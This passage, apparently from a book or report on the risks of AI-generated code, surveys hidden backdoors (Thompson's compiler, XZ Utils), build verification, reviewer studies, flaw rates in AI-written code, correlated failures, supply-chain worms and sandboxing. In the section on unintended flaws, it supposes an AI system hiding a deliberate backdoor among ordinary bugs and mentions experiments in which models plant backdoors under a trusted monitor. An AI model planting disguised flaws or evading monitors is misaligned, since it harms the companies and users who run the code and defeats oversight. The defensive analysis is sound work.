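The order in which the programs run can matter too. One program might back up the customer database, replacing the previous backup, while another deletes old accounts. If the backup runs first, the shop keeps a copy of every account, but if the deletion runs first, the new backup replaces the only copy of the deleted accounts. The 32 programs form 1,024 ordered pairs and 32,768 sequences of three, so a system that chooses a program every night soon has more possible sequences than anyone could inspect. To establish what each answer did before asking for the next, the shop would have to check the state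 of the database every morning.

A system that picks from a list of finished programs no longer writes code, and people mostly want generated code because nobody has written the program they need. For the system to keep writing new programs, people have to define the safe ones by a rule instead of listing them. One such rule is a restricted language, in which some harmful or uncheckable programs cannot be written. It can still allow an unlimited number of programs of any length.

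## How programs hide what they do, and what tests and reviewers find

Premise 3 of the narrow-output argument requires harmful outputs to be few or recognisable. To recognise a harmful program, a reader has to work out what its instructions will do later, on data that may not exist yet and in combination with files the reader hasn't opened.

### Why a reader can miss what a program does

Many instructions in a program run only under certain conditions. Suppose the online shop's program adds three years to the date of an account's last login to decide whether the account is old enough to delete. For a customer who last logged in on February 29, 2024, this gives February 29, 2027, a date that doesn't exist. Depending on the language, the program may stop with an error or carry on with a different date. A test with two old accounts and one recent one probably won't include a last login on February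 29.

This condition arises by accident, once every four years. Somebody who wants to hide a function can choose a much rarer condition, such as the arrival of one particular 64-bit number. There are 2⁶⁴ such numbers, about 18 billion billion, so a computer trying a billion per second would need about 585 years to test them all. A careful reader may do better than a test because the condition is usually somewhere in the program's text, but no method can determine what every possible program will do.

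Harm may also come from two files that each look correct. Suppose a settings file contains the line "inactive_after = 36", and its author meant 36 months. A new program in another file reads the number as days and deletes the account of anyone who has been away for more than 36 days. Reviewers of a pull request mainly see the lines that changed, so someone who approves the new program may never open the settings file, which nobody has edited for years.

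A person and a computer can even read the same program text differently. Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge described this problem in 2021 under the name Trojan Source. Computers store text as a series of characters, and some of these are invisible and control how the text is displayed, for example by switching between left-to-right English and right-to-left Arabic or Hebrew. In a program, such characters can change the order in which a person sees the words, while the computer still reads them in their stored order. A reviewer may therefore mistake an instruction that the computer will run for a harmless comment.

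Trojan Source is probably the easiest of these problems to counter, because software can search for the characters it relies on. GitHub and several makers of programming tools soon added warnings.

### Thompson's compiler

The computer often doesn't run the text that the reviewer read, because a compiler first translates it into machine code. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed that a compiler can add code that isn't in the text. He described the attack in his Turing Award lecture, published in 1984 as *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A US Air Force review had described a similar attack ten years earlier.

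Thompson altered a compiler so that it recognised the source code of the Unix login command, which checks passwords, and added a backdoor when compiling it. With only this change, anyone who read the compiler's source code would have seen the addition. But an earlier copy of the compiler has to compile each new version. Thompson therefore made his compiler recognise its own source code as well and insert both additions when compiling it. He could then delete them from the source. Anyone who compiled the clean source with the altered compiler got another altered compiler, and the source code of the login command and the compiler contained no trace of the change.

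"You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself," Thompson concluded, and he suggested that it might be more important to trust the people who wrote the software. Hardly anyone can follow the first advice, because it would mean creating their own compiler, operating system and processor. Trusting the author doesn't help much with generated code, because the author is an AI system whose trustworthiness people are trying to establish.

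According to *Trusting Trust*, thaliaarchi's notes on the lecture, Thompson used his backdoored compiler inside his own organisation until someone in another department noticed that it grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. If this second-hand account is correct, someone found the backdoor because of a small mistake in it and would never have found it by reading the source code.

### Deliberate flaws that pass for mistakes

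*Trojan horses* (LeFebvre, 1985) quotes Thompson's remark that people would call his change to the compiler a "bug" if he hadn't made it on purpose. The 2003 attempt to tamper with the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, shows how small such a change may be. The two lines somebody added to a copy of the kernel's source code seemed to check whether a user was the administrator. In the language C, two equals signs compare two values, while one sets a value. The new lines used one where the check needed two, so they made the user the administrator.

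Programmers often leave out an equals sign by accident, so a reviewer who spotted the error might have corrected it and thought no more about it. The developers became suspicious because the lines were in a copy of the code but not in the main repository, and there was no record that anyone had approved them. The change never became part of an official version of Linux.

Whether a flaw was deliberate matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to keep accepting code from the same author, though not to the person repairing the program. In 2003, the route the lines had taken was good evidence of intent. But an AI system that works for a company delivers all its code by the normal route, so the route would not help distinguish a deliberate flaw from a mistake.

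### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of free file-compression programs included in most Linux systems. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to the project. Other accounts, probably controlled by the same person or group, pressed its volunteer maintainer, Lasse Collin, to accept more help. Jia Tan eventually gained the right to publish new versions, and the version released in February 2024 contained a backdoor. It let whoever held a secret key run commands on an affected machine through SSH, the usual program for logging in to a Linux computer remotely.

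Jia Tan had split the backdoor across several places. Its machine code was in two compressed files among the project's test data. A compression program needs damaged and unusual files for its tests, so nobody expects to be able to read them. The script that started unpacking the code wasn't in the public repository, so a developer who built XZ from there got a clean program. The script was only in the archives that Jia Tan published with each release. Linux distributions, the organisations that put together complete Linux systems, built their packages from those archives. The script also checked its environment and acted only in the kind of build that distributions make.

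Testing was unlikely to help either, because no number of login attempts would open the backdoor without the secret key. A reviewer checking SSH had no obvious reason to look at XZ, since SSH doesn't normally use it. Several distributions had connected the two through a change they made to SSH for an unrelated purpose.

Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor because of its side effects. His report, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), describes odd symptoms he had seen over several weeks on a test version of the Linux distribution Debian. SSH logins used a lot of processor time and took about half a second longer than before, and valgrind, a tool that looks for memory errors, reported problems. Freund first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's package, but then traced the cause to the XZ archives themselves. He published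 his findings on March 29, 2024, before the stable versions of the major distributions had adopted the new version of XZ.

Freund's discovery may be evidence that open source code protects its users, because an outsider was able to investigate and had an answer within weeks. It also depended on a delay that a more careful attacker might have avoided, and on Freund's rare combination of skill and curiosity. The known backdoors are only the ones that somebody found, so we can't use them to estimate how many remain.

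Jia Tan needed more than two years to gain the maintainer's trust. An AI system that already writes most of a company's code has similar access from the start, although it usually isn't allowed to publish a release by itself.

### Checking that a program matches its source

The most widely used defense against attacks that happen after the review is the reproducible build. Normally, two people who build the same source code get slightly different files, because the build records the time or processes files in a different order. In a reproducible build, the developers remove these differences so that the same source and tools always produce exactly the same file. Independent groups can then build the program themselves and compare their files with the published one. If someone has broken into the publisher's build machine and added a backdoor, the files won't match.

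This comparison misses a backdoor if everyone starts from the same compromised compiler or source code. If all the groups use Thompson's compiler, they all get the same backdoor and their files match. Everyone who built XZ from the official archive would also have got the same backdoored library. Comparing the archive with the repository would have shown the extra script, but release archives often contained build scripts that weren't in the repository, so the difference alone might not have alarmed anyone.

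Bootstrappable builds address the risk of a compromised compiler. People usually compile a compiler with an older version of itself, and that version with an older one, in a chain that starts with machine code that nobody can easily read. A bootstrappable build starts instead with a very small program that a person can check by hand. That program builds a slightly more capable tool from readable source, which builds the next, until the chain reaches a modern compiler. In 2022 the Guix distribution did this starting from a 357-byte program. The build still depends on the processor, and Thompson warned that a flaw at that level would be almost impossible to detect.

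David Wheeler's diverse double-compiling tests an existing compiler without rebuilding everything from the beginning. It needs a second compiler from a different maker. Let S be the source code of the compiler under suspicion and A the executable file that people use. T is the second compiler, and X(S) stands for the file that a compiler X produces from S. The test has four steps:

1. Compile S with A and check that the result is A again, so A(S) = A. This shows that the build is repeatable.
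2. Compile S with T, which gives B₁ = T(S). This file will look different from A because T translates programs in its own way, but it should do what S prescribes.
3. Compile S once more, this time with B₁, which gives B₂ = B₁(S).
4. Compare B₂ with A, byte by byte.

If A is clean, then A and B₁ are two translations of the same source. They should behave the same way, so they should produce the same file when they compile S. In symbols, B₂ = B₁(S) = A(S) = A. If A contains Thompson's backdoor, it still passes the check in step 1 because it reproduces itself. But a different compiler built B₁ from the clean source, so neither B₁ nor B₂ contains the backdoor, and B₂ doesn't match A.

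The second compiler, T, may have faults, as long as none of them affects how it translates the source code S. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to put a matching backdoor into both compilers, and the defender can choose T in secret. Wheeler's method suggests that Thompson was too pessimistic, at least about compilers, in thinking that no amount of source-level checking could protect people from untrusted code.

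These methods check only whether a program does what its source code specifies. An AI system that writes code usually produces the source. If it puts a flaw there, every build will reproduce the flaw and every comparison will succeed, so somebody still has to read the code.

### What human reviewers find

For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers through an online marketplace to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. No reviewer found all seven, and on average they found fewer than three. More experienced reviewers weren't reliably better. Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more that didn't exist, so some of them may just have been more willing to call something a problem.

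Several reviewers are better than one, but it's hard to know by how much. If five reviewers each independently had a one-in-three chance of finding a particular flaw, the probability that all five would miss it would be (2/3)⁵, or about 13%. In practice their chances aren't independent, because a flaw that is subtle for one reviewer is usually subtle for the next.

Larissa Braz and colleagues asked 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience, to review code that failed to check its input properly (*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, 2021). Participants found the flaw more often when the code made it easy to see how an attack would work. The researchers then told those who had missed it that the code had a vulnerability, and many found it on a second look, but 60 of the 146 (41%) still couldn't find it.

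A warning helps because it tells people to look for a flaw instead of checking whether the program does its job. Results for AI-written code, reported in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026), are consistent with this. The creators of SecurityEval, a set of security tests, examined code from the early AI assistant GitHub Copilot. An automatic scanner found the flaw they were looking for in 18% of the samples, but they found it in 74% when they inspected the samples by hand. They were experts who knew exactly which flaw each sample might contain. An ordinary reviewer doesn't know which flaw to look for, and may not know that there is one.

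Both reviewer studies predate today's coding agents and used small amounts of code. A programmer who merges dozens of generated changes a day has less time for each, so the results may well overstate how much reviewers catch now. But a company's own staff know their software better than a stranger hired for one review.

### Unintended flaws in AI-written code

How much a reviewer's mistakes matter depends on how many flaws there are to find. Three tests from 2026 measured how often AI models write vulnerable code when the request doesn't mention security. Veracode (2026) published one in October. Ilya Kabanov of the research organisation The Weather Report ran another, which appeared in July as Checkmarx's *Capability Without Security*. Veracode and Checkmarx both sell products that look for flaws in code, so they benefit from alarming results. Checkmarx initiated and paid for Kabanov's study,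 but he kept control of its design and conclusions. Santos de Moura and colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum ran the third test.

| Test | Tasks and models | What counts as a pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veracode | 80 tasks, each to complete one function; 18 models | The code compiles, and Veracode's scanner doesn't find the flaw that the task invites | 62% of tasks passed on average, 73% for the two best models |
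| Kabanov, for Checkmarx | 200 tasks, from short pieces of code to new features in real projects; 4 models | The code works and lacks the flaw that the task invites | 83–95% worked, 24–36% worked and were secure |
| Santos de Moura and colleagues | 119 tasks, each to complete one function; 32 models, 100 programs per task and model | The program passes a test of its function and also withstands an attack | For the newest main models, 13–28% of programs worked but were insecure |

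The testers chose tasks in which it is easy to go wrong, and the results depend heavily on that choice, so none of these figures is the share of all AI-written code that has a vulnerability. Veracode's tasks cover four kinds of flaw. Models passed 84% of the tasks about database commands, where the danger is the search box that passes a visitor's text straight to the database, and 87% of those about encryption. They passed only 18% of the tasks about cross-site scripting, in which a visitor's text on a web page runs as code in other people's browsers, and 13% of those about log injection, in which a visitor's text creates a false entry in the program's records. A test with only the first two kinds of task would have made AI code look rather safe. These four figures average about 50%, well below 62%, so they probably include older models.

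A program can pass Veracode's test without working. The 2025 edition of Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* acknowledges that a model could pass by leaving out the risky operation, although a manual check of a small sample found this to be extremely rare. A pass also covers only the one flaw the task was designed around.

Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (summer 2026) attributes the poor results on log injection and cross-site scripting to missing information. A model that sees only one function can't tell whether text came from a visitor or from the shop's own staff. The report calls this an architectural limitation that more training data won't solve. That seems too strong, since a coding agent can open the other files. Missing information also can't be the whole explanation, because part of Kabanov's test gave the models entire projects to work in and they still produced mostly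 insecure code.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced SusVibes, a collection of tasks from real open-source projects, and found that 79.3% of the AI solutions that worked were insecure. In one task, the agent had to add to a program called GitPython a function for copying a repository. A solution could copy the repository correctly and still fail the security test because it didn't check for unsafe options.

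The poor results on SusVibes show that AI-generated code that works is often insecure, and someone who tries out a program only to see whether it works won't notice the vulnerabilities. The results don't show that AI models write worse code than people. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* selected 186 tasks for which human programmers had originally submitted vulnerable code, so those programmers would have scored zero. Improta and colleagues point out that security tests of AI code typically have no human-written version to compare with.

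Checkmarx presents Kabanov's main result, 24–36%, as the secure share of the code that worked, while a press article, *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026), presents it as the secure share of all answers. Because most of the code worked, the two figures differ by about six percentage points at most.

### Whether newer models write safer code

Veracode's average rose from 56% in July to 62% in October, which the company called the first meaningful improvement since the tests began in 2025. The two averages cover different sets of models, 11 in July and 18 in October. Veracode also announced a record of 73%, up from 68% in July, but according to its summer report, GPT-5 Mini had reached 72% the year before, just one point lower.

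The university study gives a clearer picture because it tested three generations of models from each of seven families on the same tasks. In every family, the newest main model wrote more working, secure code than the oldest. For OpenAI's models, the share of programs that worked but were insecure fell by about 20 percentage points from the first generation to the second, then stopped falling. For Google's main models, that share was nearly the same in the third generation as in the first. Google's share of working programs rose from 69% to 94%, and its share of programs that were both working and secure rose by about as much.

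New models also made mistakes that older ones had avoided. For example, in several tasks that involved searching text for a pattern, the older models wrote a plain search. The newest main models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote a more powerful kind, which an attacker can overload with a carefully chosen pattern. A company that has checked one model's code therefore can't assume that the next model's code needs less checking.

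Flaw rates like these would also make a deliberate flaw harder to identify. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 programs, of which 200 contain unintended flaws and one contains a backdoor that looks like a mistake. A reviewer who found and fixed all 201 flawed programs would remove the backdoor without knowing it was deliberate. A reviewer who found two-thirds of them would have a one-in-three chance of missing the backdoor. Researchers run experiments in which AI models plant backdoors in solutions to programming problems while a trusted model monitors them.

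### AI systems as reviewers

AI models are much better at finding vulnerabilities than the code they write would suggest. Schneier on Security's *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting* (February 2026) quoted an account of how Claude Opus 4.6, since overtaken by newer models, found serious flaws in software. Earlier automatic methods mostly fed programs random input to see what broke. Opus 4.6 instead read the code as a human researcher would and looked at past fixes to find similar problems. The account doesn't give the share of flaws the model missed, so it can't be compared directly with the studies of human reviewers.

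In Kabanov's study, models could often name the right defence when asked. In several cases, a model described the defence in its planning notes but still wrote vulnerable code. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on secure code generation, calls this the knowledge-actuation gap. If models have the knowledge, a separate review should put some of it to use, much as a warning helped some of Braz's participants.

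In Kabanov's tests, a general instruction to follow good security practice added only 1 to 8 percentage points on the tasks in real projects. Telling the models to reason harder didn't improve security and halved the number of working solutions. When a model had to list the possible threats before writing code, 43–49% of its answers were both working and secure. When it also reviewed the code for security afterwards, the range rose to 47–56%. The two steps together used four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone, and about half of the answers still failed.

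False alarms add to the work of automatic review. According to Express Computer, about half of the security issues that came up in Kabanov's study were false positives. At that rate, a team has to investigate about two warnings to find each real flaw, and after enough false alarms people may stop looking closely.

Better tools can prevent a flaw that reviewers would otherwise have to find. Some tasks in the Bochum study involved signed tokens, which websites use to recognise visitors who have already logged in. The program has to check the token's signature, and it should accept only the signing method that the website chose. Across all 32 models, 73% of the working programs written in Go got this wrong, compared with only 4% of those in Python. Santos de Moura and colleagues traced the difference to the Python library that reads the tokens. It requires the programmer to name a signing method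 first, so almost every Python program named one.

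## How one program comes to run on many systems

The Python library that made programmers name a signing method prevented the same flaw in many programs at once. A flaw in the library itself would have affected every program that relied on the faulty part. The harm a flawed program does therefore depends partly on how many systems run it.

Anyone who has a program can copy it exactly, at almost no cost. Reusing a bridge design takes new steel, new foundations and months of work, and inspectors check each bridge. If the first bridge cracks, there may still be time to stop the others. A car factory also repeats its design faults, but a software company can update as many machines in an hour as the factory builds over several years.

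Much code reaches a computer without anyone there choosing it. Programmers rely on libraries, ready-made collections of code for common tasks such as reading dates. They usually get libraries from package registries, public sites such as npm for the language JavaScript and PyPI for Python, where anyone can publish a package. Packages depend on other packages, so a company that installs ten may receive hundreds. When an author publishes a new version, the company's build program may fetch it automatically, and many finished programs update themselves over the internet. People who have never exchanged a file may also end up with similar code because they asked the same AI model for it.

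### The same average with a different spread

Suppose 10,000 online shops each use a program that deletes old accounts, and each program has a 1% chance of a serious flaw. If 10,000 programmers write these programs independently, the expected number of flawed programs is 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically is from this average, is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10. The number will almost always be between 70 and 130.

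If all the shops instead run copies of one program, there is a 99% chance that no shop has the flaw and a 1% chance that all 10,000 have it. The average number of affected shops is again 100, but the standard deviation is 10,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 995.

A shop faces the same 1% risk whether it has its own program or shares one with the other 9,999 shops. Its customers and suppliers are better off when the programs differ, because if 100 shops fail, they can turn to the other 9,900. Sharing a program also helps attackers, since one flaw gets them into every shop.

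Most real cases lie somewhere in between. Let n be the number of shops, p the chance of a flaw in each, and ρ the correlation between the flaws of any two shops, which is 0 for independent programs and 1 for copies. The standard deviation σ is then given by

σ² = n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1) ρ]

With ρ = 0.01, learning that one shop has a flaw raises the chance that any other shop has one from 1% to only about 2%. Someone comparing two shops would hardly notice this, but across 10,000 shops, σ rises from 10 to 100.

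### The CrowdStrike update

The security company CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of an attack. On July 19, 2024, an update to Falcon made Windows computers crash (CrowdStrike, *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)*, 2024). The company released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft put the number of affected devices at 8.5 million (Doan and Day, *The worst IT catastrophe ever*, 2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows devices, but the outage was worldwide, and screens at London's Gatwick Airport warned of possible delays.

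The faulty file contained settings, not program code. A separate program should have rejected it but had a bug. CrowdStrike had also relied on a test in March and on four earlier updates of the same type, all of which had worked.

The company tested changes to Falcon's code on its own computers, then on those of early adopters, before releasing them to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither precaution applied to the settings files, which the company sent out quickly so that Falcon could respond to new threats.

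### Worms in a package registry

The CrowdStrike failure was an accident. *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes a deliberate attack that also used normal distribution routes. In September 2025, a worm known as Shai-Hulud infected more than 500 packages on npm. It stole developers' login details and used them to publish infected versions of other packages. Some people who install packages also publish their own, so each infection could lead to more.

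Slammer needed a particular software flaw, but Shai-Hulud spread through the registry's normal functions, publishing and installing packages. A company could receive it through a package that none of its programmers had chosen, so CISA told companies to check the packages their own packages depend on. CISA also advised them to pin their packages, which means telling the build program to use one exact version, in this case a safe one released before September 16.

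Similar attacks continued in 2026. In May, someone used a compromised account to publish 639 malicious versions of npm packages in one hour, according to ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?* *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that another worm compromised more than 400 packages in August. Companies' build programs install the same packages repeatedly, and not every install would have fetched an infected version, so the two billion installs in the title are not a count of victims.

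Npm now holds each new release for 5 to 15 minutes while it is scanned automatically. But ITPro reports that 111 days after the original attack, four packages containing an exact copy of the May worm got through. Exact copies are the easiest malware to detect, because a scanner only has to compare a file's fingerprint with a list.

### One model and many askers

AI models sometimes tell people to install packages that don't exist. An attacker can register one of these names and put malicious code under it, but the attack works only if a model suggests the same name to somebody else.

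Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, tested how often this happens. They had 16 models write 576,000 code samples and found 205,474 different invented names. They then took 500 requests that had produced an invented name and repeated each one ten times. The same name came back more than once in 58% of cases, including 43% where it came back all ten times, and never came back in 39%. A model therefore repeats many of its invented names consistently, so an attacker can discover them by asking ordinary questions.

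Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same requests to five newer models from four companies. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned didn't exist, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024. Together, the five models invented 2,282 different names, including 104 that all five invented. Churilov suggests that the companies trained their models on similar public texts, some of which refer to a package by an informal name.

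So far, few people seem to have exploited this. Only about 1% of the invented names became real packages within six months, and Churilov could confirm malware in just one of them. The models suggested at least 23 other names that had belonged to malicious packages, which the registries had since removed. The models couldn't look up packages. Many coding agents can, but a lookup catches an invented name only if no one has registered it yet.

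People do install such packages. The researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under an invented name and counted 30,000 downloads in three months, according to Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*. Some downloads were probably automatic.

Different models also produce some of the same types of vulnerability. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Kahn and Hastings, 2026) compared the code that ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini wrote in response to identical requests. Of the 17 types of vulnerability found, 9 appeared in code from all three. A shared type of flaw is a weaker similarity than an identical flaw, but it still gives attackers a good idea of where to look.

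Having AI systems check each other's code may not remove these shared weaknesses. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied groups of AI agents that wrote and reviewed code over several rounds. The groups reduced the overall rate of vulnerabilities by up to 50%. But in the code that the reviewers rated fit for use, some types of vulnerability became more common from round to round, and these were often the same types across different models. One was log injection, the flaw that models did worst on in Veracode's tests.

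Models also tend to make the same mistakes outside programming. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would probably agree more than 33% of the time. But the more accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies. If that also holds for code, better models would make fewer mistakes, but a larger fraction of those mistakes would be shared between models.

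### Separate authors who fail together

One remedy is to have several authors write the same program independently. In N-version programming, a computer runs all the versions on the same input and accepts the majority answer. If three versions each fail independently on one input in 1,000, at least two will fail on the same input only about three times in a million.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that determines from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the task. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the main experiment, which ran a million more.

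Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded in more than 99.9% of the tests. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs should have failed together in about 126 tests. They did so in 1,255, and in two of those, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities often failed together too.

Some students had made the same mistake in geometry. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and these students forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places. They cautioned that they had tested only one problem. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms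 of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used the original specification and varied the agent, the model and the programming language. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 initial tests. In the million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected. Again geometry caused many of the shared failures. To find the smallest circle that contains three points, several programs used the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger.

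The AI agents' programs had about four times as many joint failures as expected, compared with ten times for the students' programs. This doesn't show that AI agents are more independent than people, because the ratio depends heavily on which programs are in the group. Among the 18 Python programs alone, 24 joint failures were expected and 419 occurred.

Voting still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs. The average fell from 387 failures for a single program to 131 for a group. These averages probably overstate how much voting helps a typical program, because one very poor program failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of the single-program average. Two better programs can easily outvote it, but voting can't correct an error that two of the three share.

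*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems and 12 models, several of them small or old. A vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently, compared with 24% when all five came from the same model. Rewording the request made little difference. No mix of models did better than the best single model.

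For the 10,000 shops, this means that writing each shop's program separately lowers ρ, but not to zero. Using several different models lowers it more than asking one model 10,000 times.

### Where generated programs still differ

Programs with similar wording may still solve a problem in different ways. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) examined 61,565 programs that people submitted to competitions on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests, between 2019 and mid-2026. The programs' wording became more similar after AI assistants appeared, but Burtch found no evidence that people's approaches to the problems did.

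The submissions converged most clearly in their choice of seed, an arbitrary number that programmers set so that a calculation with random steps gives the same result each time. Programmers have long liked 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, about 42% of the submissions with a seed used that number, and in May 2026, 91.9% did. Burtch attributes this to people telling the AI which method to use and leaving such details to it.

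This is reassuring to anyone worried that AI will make all software the same, though competitors on Kaggle have an unusually strong reason to try something different. Burtch's explanation is less reassuring for security. People who ask for a program often leave the model to decide how it should check a visitor's input, so thousands of programs with different purposes may share the same weak check.

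### Repairs and scrutiny

The example of the 10,000 shops leaves out two advantages of shared code. The first is that a fix can spread by the same routes as a flaw. If all the shops use one library, its maintainer can fix a flaw once and publish a new version, whereas if 100 separately written programs have 100 different flaws, somebody has to find and fix each one.

The second is that widely used code attracts more scrutiny, as the discovery of the XZ backdoor suggests. If extra scrutiny lowered the chance of a flaw in the shared program from 1% to 0.1%, the expected number of shops running flawed code would fall from 100 to 10. But all 10,000 shops would still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing together, so a regulator worried about a general breakdown might prefer several programs.

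Fixes don't always spread as easily as flaws. Withdrawing the CrowdStrike update protected computers that connected later, but it didn't revive those that had already crashed. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* explains that staff had to apply the workaround by hand on each computer unless they could automate it. The update had spread in 78 minutes. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99% of the Windows computers running Falcon were back online by July 29, ten days later.

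Generated code can have the disadvantages of sharing without these advantages. Suppose 1,000 shops ask the same model for a deletion program and receive slightly different programs with the same flaw. Each program is in a private repository that only that shop's staff can examine. A shop that finds the flaw doesn't know which other shops have it, and there is no common package through which to send them a repair. The model's developer can train the next version to avoid the mistake, but that doesn't change the programs already in use. A model that recommends a well-maintained library may leave the shops safer than one that writes the same function anew for each of them, even though a flaw in the library could affect them all.

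### Staged rollout

A supplier that controls its updates can limit the damage by sending each one to a few systems first. In such a staged rollout, 100 of the 10,000 shops might receive a new program on Monday, another 1,000 on Tuesday and the rest on Wednesday. If the program has a flaw that causes trouble within hours, the supplier stops after the first 100. With a 1% chance of such a flaw, the expected number of affected shops falls from 100 to 1.

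A staged rollout would probably have caught the CrowdStrike fault, because the computers crashed as soon as they loaded the file. The company promised to use staged rollouts for its settings files, and by August 6 it had added more deployment stages and checks, according to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024).

The method works less well for flaws that rarely cause visible trouble. If a flaw has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing visible trouble in any given shop on any given day, there is about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) that the first 100 shops get through Monday without trouble, and the supplier would then most likely continue. A backdoor activated by a secret key would pass every stage, since it causes no trouble until somebody uses it.

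Staging also slows down repairs. When an update closes a vulnerability that attackers already know about, the shops in the last group stay exposed for two more days. CrowdStrike sent its settings files to everyone at once for this reason. Companies that use package registries face the same choice, but have no supplier to organise the stages. If they pin their packages and wait a week before accepting a new version, others have time to discover a worm in it, but they also go a week without any security fix the new version contains.

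## Running generated code in a sandbox

A sandbox limits the harm a faulty program can do on each system, whereas a staged rollout limits how many systems it can harm. The sandbox's limits apply whatever the program does, so nobody has to predict its behavior, which is impossible for programs in general. This suits generated code, which people often want to run before anyone has read it.

### The confinement problem

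People ran programs they didn't trust long before AI systems wrote any. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Butler Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. For example, an accountant might run a rented tax program on a client's books. Even if the operating system stops the program from opening any other files, the program can still calculate the wrong tax or pass the books to the program's owner. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

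The tax program might write the data into a file that its owner can read, or send a message to another program. It might also encode a few bits in the bill, since the owner gets a copy. Lampson also described covert channels, which nobody designed to carry information. For example, the tax program could switch between heavy calculation and reading from the disk. A second program on the same machine could detect its own work slowing down and speeding up, and read the pattern as ones and zeros. Such a channel may be very slow, but with a suitable code it will carry the message as long as the tax program has any effect on the machine's performance.

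Lampson's simplest rule was total isolation, in which the confined program never calls another program. He thought this impractical, because even a request to read a file is a call to the operating system. His workable version allows calls to programs that are either trusted or confined themselves. The confined program must also keep no information from one run to the next, since it could otherwise collect data and hand it over when its owner next calls it. To block a covert channel, the operating system can slow the program down or add meaningless disk activity that hides the pattern. If that is too inefficient, the customer can accept a small leak and cap its rate.

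*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes least privilege among its design principles for secure systems. Under this principle, every program should run with only the permissions its job requires. A program that adds up orders needs to read the orders but not the staff's passwords. But on most computers, a program gets all the permissions of the person who starts it, so somebody has to remove the unnecessary ones.

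### Layers of isolation

By itself, a program can only calculate. To open a file, use the network or start another program, it has to send a request, called a system call, to the operating system's kernel. Linux has more than 350 system calls. Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift (2020) point out in *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* that each one is a possible route of attack, because a flaw in how the kernel handles a call may let a program bypass the system's protections.

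The most lightweight protection uses features that the kernel already has. The program runs under a user account with few permissions, and a filter allows only the system calls on a list. The program can still reach any file that the account can open, and the protection depends on the whole kernel handling the allowed calls correctly. Filtering barely slows the program, but somebody has to write the list. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) reports that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls and a typical installation of Ubuntu Linux needs 224. If the list is too short, the program fails, and if it's too long, the filter hardly protects anything. A good list is especially hard to write for generated code, because somebody has to write it before the program exists.

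A program in a container sees only its own files, processes and network connection, and the kernel limits the program's memory and processor time. Containers are convenient, and *The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) found that the common kind took about a second to set up and remove. But all the containers on a machine share one kernel. Docker, a widely used container program, blocks only 44 system calls by default, so a program that exploits a kernel flaw through any other call may gain control of the whole machine.

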